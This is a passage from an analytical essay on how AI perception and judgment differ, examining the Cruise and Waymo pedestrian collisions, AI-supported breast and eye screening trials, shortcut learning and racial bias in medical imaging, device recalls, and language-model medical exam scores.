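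Cruise's staff described the sequence as too bizarre to plan for. People are rarely thrown from one lane into another, and no human driver could have done much in the 0.78 seconds after the pedestrian entered the car's lane. But Exponent found that the car could have avoided her completely by braking at that moment. The car also had more than two seconds' notice that something terrible had happened next to it. Many drivers who saw a car hit a pedestrian in the next lane would brake without working out where she might land. Exponent accepts that the car's failure to anticipate her return to its lane contributed to the collision.

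#### How the pullover caused further injury

After a collision, an automated car is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. For a light scrape along the side, pulling over is sensible because it gets the car out of moving traffic. The public had also heavily criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

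Much of this failure, too, was in perception. The software chose the pullover based on false information. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. The lidar sensors could not see well close to the car or underneath it.

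The decision to move was also poor, given how little information the car had. It had tracked a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before impact, then hit something and could no longer detect her. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until a remote assistant has checked the scene. By the threshold formula, the car should stay put if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that somebody is underneath. It waited a twentieth of a second, and was already pulling over by the time remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

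The car might have gone up to 100 feet if her body had not caused a wheel to slip. The software had a rule for impaired movement, so it stopped the car when the wheel slipped, without recognising the cause. This was lucky, but it shows how useful a general rule to stop when something is wrong can be.

Koopman uses the case to argue against what he calls the sensor-based safety narrative. He writes that "sensors and fast reactions only present the possibility of safety", and that a car also needs robust classification and tracking. His criticism is therefore partly about perception, as the term is used here, so the case doesn't separate judgment from perception as clearly as the flood recall does. He also warns readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since Cruise paid for them and Exponent's is heavily redacted in places, which makes their admissions more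 credible than their excuses.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving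 System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The public has no log of what the car sensed and when. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. On this account, the car's perception worked as well as it could have, and its response was excellent. Waymo adds that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14, so if Waymo is right, its car probably spared her a much worse injury.

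#### The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo attributes the 14 mph figure to a "peer-reviewed model". KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reproduces Waymo's statement with those words linked to the company's post *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022). The post describes NIEON, a simulated driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict.

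The model measures response time from the moment another road user does something the driver didn't expect. The simulated driver reacts faster when the situation develops suddenly, such as when the car ahead brakes hard, than when it develops gradually. Waymo's researchers fitted these response times to data from real drivers who were looking at the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can make the simulated driver react faster or slower by changing one parameter, which is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo didn't specify which setting it used in its statement on Santa Monica.

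*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, tested the model on 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the attentive driver prevented 10. The software also left a lower risk of serious injury than the attentive driver did in every case.

The paper distinguishes collision avoidance (braking or swerving urgently once a conflict has begun) from conflict avoidance (driving so that no conflict arises). Its examples of conflict avoidance include keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions" (places where something could be hidden). The modeled attentive driver makes none of these choices, because the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated car, including its speed.

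If Waymo used the model the same way for Santa Monica, it gave the attentive driver the car's own approach speed of 17 mph. Waymo's statement doesn't describe the simulation, but the phrase "in this same situation" fits this reading. In that case, the comparison shows that the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but it can't show whether a careful person would have been going 17 mph past that queue.

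#### What a lower approach speed would have done

A simple calculation separates the two effects. If a car slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *u* to speed *v* over a distance *d*, then

u² − v² = 2 × a × d

For the Waymo car, u² − v² was 17² − 6², or 253. With equally hard braking over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl if its approach speed had been at most √253, or about 16 mph, which is 1 mph slower than it was going.

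Waymo's own figures also show how much later the attentive driver braked. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes (17² − 14²) / 253, or 37%, of the distance that the car had for braking. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car had 3.6 metres and the driver 1.3. The difference of 2.3 metres takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. Applying the same 0.3-second delay at other speeds gives these approximate results:

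| Approach speed | Impact speed with Waymo's reaction | Impact speed with the attentive driver's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive person approaching at 12 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo car, which approached at 17 mph, even though the person would have reacted later. The speeds in the table are the same however hard the drivers brake, as long as both brake equally hard.

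The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The girl appears when the car is at the same point on the road, whatever its speed.
- Braking is constant and takes full effect at once.
- The attentive driver's delay is the same at every speed, although in Waymo's model it would probably be somewhat longer when the situation develops more slowly.
- The published speeds of 17, 14 and 6 mph are exact, although Waymo says "approximately" for the first two and "under" for the third.

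The calculation also leaves out the girl's movement, which probably makes it understate the benefit of going slower. She came from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A slower car would have reached that point later, and she might have got across even if it hadn't stopped.

Fast reaction and prior caution are therefore separate sources of safety, and one can partly replace the other. Quick detection helps a driver react fast, but caution depends on what the driver does before a hazard is visible, such as a child hidden by a stopped school bus.

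#### Would a typical human driver have done worse?

A human driver going at the school zone's posted limit of 25 mph would probably have hit the pedestrian harder. At that speed, an attentive driver would hardly have begun to brake, and the impact would have had about 17 times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo's model also assumes an unrealistically good driver, one who Waymo says "simply does not exist in the human population". Real drivers look at their phones, or at children in the back seat. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision.

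The car's software set a speed 8 mph below the limit, for whatever reason. Waymo's record contains other evidence of caution. In Waymo's earlier simulations of fatal crashes, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing for a vehicle about to turn across its path. The 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians would be hard to explain by quick braking alone.

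Koopman uses a higher standard. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Waymo's attentive driver falls between the two standards because it combines a good driver's reactions with the speed set by the automated car.

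In hindsight, one can always find a speed at which a given collision would not have happened, and a car that crawled past every parked vehicle would be a nuisance and might cause rear-end crashes. But here there was plenty of warning. The car had just let someone out in front of the school, at the time when parents drop off their children, and it was passing a line of stopped vehicles. Driving at 12 mph for a few seconds would have had almost no downside. A more persuasive defence is that 17 mph was already a considerable reduction and that the girl crossed in an unexpected place. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports, citing police, that she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. However, school zones exist because children do this.

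A 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. By the calculation above, the car would have stopped in time if it had stayed at 15 mph for those 40 feet. It may still have obeyed the limit inside the zone, since it could have gained 2 mph by accelerating gently afterward. But obeying a posted limit is a poor measure of caution, because the danger of hitting a hidden child doesn't change at the sign.

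NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were about. The agency noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It said it would examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. Whether the car was cautious enough is a question of judgment, and Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver cannot settle it.

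A newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), might help. Waymo (2026), which developed it with Delft University of Technology, introduced it in June 2026. Unlike models of last-second reactions, ReD can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids a conflict. Letting it choose its own speed on the approach to the queue would be a much better test of caution. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention Santa Monica, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could try this if they had the details of the scene. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has called on Waymo to release its video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

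The NTSB is conducting its own investigation to determine the probable cause and intends to recommend safety measures. As of November 2026, neither agency appeared to have announced an outcome.

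## Medical imaging: from finding abnormalities to helping patients

A driverless car that detects a child in the road has to act alone within a second or two, whereas in breast screening the steps from detection to action take weeks and people carry out most of them. Someone notices a suspicious area on a mammogram and decides whether it warrants a *callback*, which means asking the woman to return for further tests. Those tests may lead to a biopsy, and the biopsy to treatment. Treating her now benefits her only if she ends up better off than she would have with later treatment or none. Better image reading can improve the early steps without improving the outcome, and most studies measure only part of the sequence.

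| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads old images whose outcome is known | How well it tells cancers from healthy tissue | Whether anyone would have acted on its findings |
| Software reads new images, but doctors don't see the results | The same, with current patients and equipment | The same |
| Doctors use the software in routine screening | Cancers found, callbacks, biopsies | Which of the cancers would have done harm |
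| Randomised trial with follow-up | Cancers that surface after a normal result | Deaths, unless the trial is very large and long |

### Two large studies of breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but a radiologist always made the decision.

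Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the trial, 29% more than the 5.0 found under double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44% (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If the radiologists had found more cancers simply by calling back more women on weaker evidence, specificity would have fallen. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026) that the AI was "not merely" an "amplifier of suspicions". He also pointed out that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

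The German study, PRAIM, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked.

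After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval: 5.7% to 30.8%). The callback rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without.

The conclusion that AI did not increase callbacks depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, including with a dummy intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none. The finding is credible, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, and some of the researchers work for Vara.

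PRAIM also has unusually good figures on what happens between detection and action. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

- the software rated 3,959 mammograms as highly suspicious
- radiologists had judged 2,233 of these normal, and so saw an alert
- they changed their minds about 1,077
- 541 of those women got a callback, and 204 had cancer

If every alert had led straight to a callback, there would have been 2,233 callbacks instead of 541, so the radiologists' judgment spared up to 1,692 women further tests. Nobody knows yet how many cancers the radiologists missed by rejecting alerts, because some of the 1,156 they rejected may have been correct. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

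How much a better AI reader helps depends on which radiologist it assists or replaces. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which AI support for a single radiologist raised detection by 13.8%, and the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection stayed about the same or rose slightly. The review calculates an average effect across these and MASAI but advises against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

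In most of these studies, a person still decided what to do about each finding. The studies are strong evidence that better perception can improve a system in which people supply much of the judgment. They provide much less evidence about a machine that decides alone. Gommers told ecancer (*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026) that MASAI does not support replacing healthcare professionals.

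### Why interval cancers are a better test than detection rates

A higher detection rate may not help patients, because some cancers would never have caused symptoms or death. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*. A woman treated for such a breast cancer goes through surgery or radiotherapy without benefit, yet her case still raises the detection rate. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives published estimates of overdiagnosis that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on study design and methods.

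Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and they don't include harmless cancers that are never found. If a new way of reading mammograms reduces their number, it has probably caught some cancers that would have caused harm.

In MASAI, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group had interval cancers, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. News reports described this as a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. It showed that radiologists could do far less reading without many more interval cancers, but it did not establish whether the number fell.

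The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), which looks encouraging. However, many cancers appear in all three counts, so these are not separate pieces of evidence, and Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive only.

Better image reading can catch only some interval cancers, because many are invisible or don't yet exist at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they found no visible sign of cancer, even though they knew the woman had later been diagnosed.

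Software can also get better at detecting cancers that radiologists already find without getting better at detecting interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% with the older version.

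### What the extra cancers were

MASAI's counts give some idea of how much overdiagnosis there could be. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer.

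Chance alone would produce a gap of 65 or more only about 2% of the time. Some of the 65 are probably cancers that would have surfaced at the next screening round or later, and finding those sooner is the purpose of early detection. Others may be overdiagnosed. The trial results don't yet show how many of the 65 belong to each group.

Overdiagnosis also affects sensitivity, because each extra cancer found at screening is added to both the number of cancers detected and the total number of cancers. If all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, which is an extreme assumption, the AI group's sensitivity to the remaining cancers would be 273 out of 355, or 77%. That is still higher than the control group's 74%, but the difference is only half that in the published figures.

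*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes a more favourable view. It notes that most of MASAI's additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Invasive cancers are more likely to do harm than those still confined to a milk duct (ductal carcinoma in situ). But a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to ever cause harm, particularly in an older woman.

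In PRAIM, more than half of the additional cancers were in situ, the kind that raises the most concern about overdiagnosis. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive ones rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues accept the concern about overdiagnosis and say two to three years of follow-up should help settle it.

If the women in MASAI's AI group have fewer cancers than the control group in later screening rounds, the trial found many of the extra ones early. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to use AI, which could make this comparison misleading. If radiologists also use AI to read the control group's next mammograms, they will find harmless cancers there too, and these will look like cancers that mattered and that AI would have found earlier.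 None of the published MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted growths on the video, compared with 40.4% without it. Adenomas can turn into cancer, but most of the additional adenomas were smaller than 10 mm, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

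### What a different threshold would change

In MASAI, standard reading led to about 19 callbacks per 1,000 women, made up of 5.0 cancers and about 14 false alarms. Reading with AI led to about 21 callbacks, made up of 6.4 cancers and about 15 false alarms. Finding more than one additional cancer for two additional callbacks is a very good trade-off if the cancer is one that matters.

The trial tested only one way of deciding whom to call back. To see what a stricter or looser one might do, suppose that each woman's mammogram gives a suspicion score, and that the scores of women with and without cancer follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the average for healthy women, and the curves are d standard deviations apart, then

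sensitivity = Φ(d − z) and specificity = Φ(z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. MASAI's sensitivity of 80.5% and specificity of 98.5% give z = 2.17 and d = 3.03. Keeping d fixed and moving z gives the outer columns of this table, based on the 7.9 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group:

| Per 1,000 women | Stricter threshold (modelled) | MASAI's AI group | Looser threshold (modelled) |
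|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| False alarms | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Callbacks | 13 | 21 | 37 |

Moving from the stricter threshold to the one used in the trial adds about 12 false alarms for each additional cancer found. Moving from the trial's threshold to the looser one adds about 27, calculated from unrounded figures. By the threshold rule, the looser setting is worthwhile only if missing one of those additional cancers is at least 27 times as bad as a false alarm, and the required ratio is higher if some of the cancers are harmless. Radiologists don't apply a single numerical threshold, so the model is only a rough guide. The software is equally good at reading images in all three columns.

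Countries already make this choice differently without AI. For every 1,000 women screened, German radiologists in PRAIM's control group called back about twice as many as Swedish radiologists in MASAI's, and found only slightly more cancers. The two groups also differed in age and other ways, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference in callbacks.

A hospital can't simply copy a threshold that worked elsewhere, either. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 old cases from the UK's National Health Service. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, and the first radiologist detected 43.7%. Both figures look low because the total includes every cancer that came to light within 39 months. The software would have called back 6.5% of women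 and the radiologist 5.5%.

The researchers then ran the software on new mammograms at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. It would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

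Throughout, the software ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as before, with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. But its threshold for recommending action did not carry over. The researchers had set it using images from about 2016, and by 2023 the clinics had newer X-ray machines and somewhat different patients. A safety argument based on the first test alone would have correctly described how well the software distinguished cancers from healthy breasts, but misjudged how many healthy women it would alarm.

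### Computer-aided detection, the earlier generation

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared results at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study.

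Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at the facilities that adopted computer-aided detection, which means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by almost 20%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, rising from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues' *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), a much larger study, also found no improvement in detection.

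The old software was much worse at perception than current systems, so these results don't predict how current systems will perform. MASAI is good evidence that they do better. The history still shows why testing the software by itself isn't enough. Hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection because it marked cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but it also marked a great many other things. PRAIM's safety net deals with this by showing a mark only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, and only for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. The later discussion of human supervisors covers how radiologists respond to such advice.

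### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can lead to blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Google developed software that detects the condition in photographs of the eye. Thailand seemed an ideal place to use it because patients there could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the software needed about ten minutes.

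For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the software required better images than busy clinics could always produce. Nurses often photographed dozens of patients in poor light. Engadget (*Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*) reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images and that those patients had to come back, even if it meant another day off work.

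Declining to read a blurred photograph is good judgment in terms of accuracy, and far safer than guessing. But someone had to decide how much blur was too much, and that decision also requires weighing the harm of rejecting a photograph against the harm of misreading it. A retake takes a few minutes at a specialist hospital, but it may cost a patient who has travelled to a rural clinic a day's pay, and some patients won't return at all. A laboratory measurement of accuracy leaves these patients out if it covers only the images that the software reads.

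A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional retina specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both.

Since then, clinics in India have used the same system on more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. Among the images that could be graded, the software correctly classified 97.0% of the cases of severe or more advanced retinopathy. It rated the other four cases as moderate. But the clinics cautiously referred everyone with moderate disease to an ophthalmologist, so those four patients got a referral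 despite the software's error.

Image quality was still a problem. The software could not grade 20.9% of the images for retinopathy, while a panel of ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the software could not grade about a third of the images. The clinics refer these patients as well, which is safe but leads to many referrals. There were more than six ungradable images for every case of severe or more advanced disease that the panel found. Google had chosen a strict quality setting to protect diagnostic accuracy, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could adjust it.

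Where there are few eye specialists, the alternative to the software is often no screening, so even a system that sends many people on unnecessary trips may save many people's sight. Google's partners in India and Thailand aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. But the studies don't report how many of the referred patients reached a specialist, got treatment and kept their sight.

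### Shortcut learning

The software in London and Thailand at least responded to signs of disease, but some models get high scores by responding to something else. A neural network learns whatever patterns help it match the labels on its training images, so if an easy clue tends to appear alongside the disease, the network may rely on that clue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this *shortcut learning* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The model appears competent until it is used on images in which the clue and the disease no longer occur together.

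In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from two US hospital systems. At one, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and at the other only about 1%. The model could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, using differences in equipment and processing unrelated to the lungs. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone was enough to score 0.86. The model scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the two systems but only 0.82 on those from a third.

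A model that relies on a shortcut can also fail the patients who most need it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. Doctors had already diagnosed and treated the patients with drains, so the model performed much worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

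In both examples, the network accurately detected something real. A reader who saw only its score would assume that it had learned to recognize the disease. The best protection against this mistake is to test the network on images from hospitals that supplied no training images, and to check its results separately for the patients for whom a missed diagnosis would be most dangerous.

### Reading race from an X-ray

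A radiologist reviewing a model's errors can recognise a chest drain, but would find it much harder to recognise a clue that no person can see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which medical experts generally can't do. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

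The researchers tested whether body mass index, breast density or the patients' diseases could explain the result, but none came close. The networks still did well when the researchers cropped or blurred the images, or filtered them until they looked almost blank to a person.

This is literally superhuman perception, and it creates a risk. Suppose doctors at a hospital have missed a disease more often in Black patients than in white ones. The training labels then mark many sick Black patients as healthy. A network that can identify race can learn from these labels that the same shadow on the lung means disease less often in a Black patient. It then gives Black patients lower scores, so more of them fall below the threshold and the software repeats the doctors' mistake. A network that could not identify race would have one fewer way to learn that mistake.

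A network's ability to identify a patient's race from an X-ray doesn't prove that it uses race when it makes a diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The same caution applies to probes of driving software. Radiologists often know a patient's race too, from the medical record, and may be biased by it.

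Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many models to detect disease in chest X-rays and in images of skin and eyes in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The more demographic information a model's internal features contained, the more its error rates tended to differ between groups. Training models not to rely on this information could narrow the differences at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy. But a model that was fair at one hospital was often unfair at another. The models that contained the least demographic information tended to stay fairest when used at other hospitals. These links with demographic information are correlations across models, so something else about the models might explain part of them, but the narrowing after retraining suggests that relying on demographic information causes some of the differences in error rates.

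The problem persists in more capable models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision–language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) studied a model trained on X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports. The model matched radiologists on average but missed disease more often than they did in several disadvantaged groups, particularly in Black women. It could also infer patients' demographic characteristics far better than the radiologists could.

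The evidence from mammography is more reassuring but limited. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage by ethnicity, age or neighbourhood deprivation in their NHS cases. But only 21 of the women with mixed ethnicity had cancer, and the researchers estimate that a reliable comparison would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. MASAI, the best trial of AI in breast screening, did not collect data on ethnicity, so it can't be used to compare ethnic groups.

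### Recalls of medical devices

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell AI software as a medical device. It clears most of these products because they are similar to a device already on the market, and this route usually requires no trial with patients. If a defect turns up later, the company issues a recall, which is often a software update, as it is for driverless cars.

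Lee and colleagues (2025) studied recalls of these devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum. Of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

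This fits the experience in London and Thailand, where a few weeks of real use exposed problems that large collections of old images had not. But the link between missing validation and recalls doesn't show that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, and a device that hardly anyone uses can have a serious fault and never be recalled. They may also release products sooner under pressure from investors, or be better at finding and reporting defects.

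Recalls also depend on somebody noticing that the software is wrong. Doctors soon notice when a program crashes, but a program that starts missing slightly more cancers looks the same from day to day. Kelly and colleagues found that callback and detection rates varied so much from week to week that a real decline would be hard to spot. Updates add to the difficulty. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the underlying AI models. Brant and colleagues recommend that companies keep checking samples of cases after release and publish the results, as the team did in India. The team believes its report was the first large-scale one of this kind for any approved AI device in eye care.

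## Language models: from exam knowledge to sound decisions

Software that reads mammograms passes its findings to a radiologist, who decides what to do about them. When a patient asks a language model about chest pain, the answer usually includes advice on what to do, and often no clinician sees that advice before the patient acts on it. Companies still rely heavily on exam results to argue that such advice is good, as OpenEvidence did when it announced its score on the medical licensing exam.

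### What knowledge exams ask

The two best-known exams of this kind are MMLU and MedQA. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option questions from 57 subjects, including law, history and physics. MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. On both exams, the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so blank and wrong answers both score zero.

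The leading models now score close to the maximum on these exams. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report MMLU scores above 90% in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and introduce a much harder exam in response. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, answered 65 of 68 MedQA questions correctly. For most of what these exams cover, premise 2 (that the system knows more than a person in the same position) is no longer in much doubt.

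But the exams leave out much of the decision. As in OpenEvidence's sample question, they list the options, and one of them is always right. Every mistake also loses one mark, whether it would have led to a needless blood test or the patient's death, so a model can get a top score without weighing one harm against another.

### Taking away the right answer

Bedi and colleagues used MedQA to test whether models work out their answers or match familiar patterns. They took 100 questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The medical facts in each question stayed the same.

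All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got between 18 and 25 fewer questions right. The researchers concluded that the models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest.

Pattern matching may explain only part of the drop. To choose "none", a model has to reject every other option, which is harder than recognising the right one. Licensing questions also often ask for the *best* step, so once that step is removed, the second-best can look acceptable. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the study didn't test any. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, had the smallest drops. Today's leading models all reason this way, so repeating the study with them would probably show smaller drops.

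Still, something like this test happens in practice. A patient may ask a model whether her headache is a migraine or a sinus infection when it is neither.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

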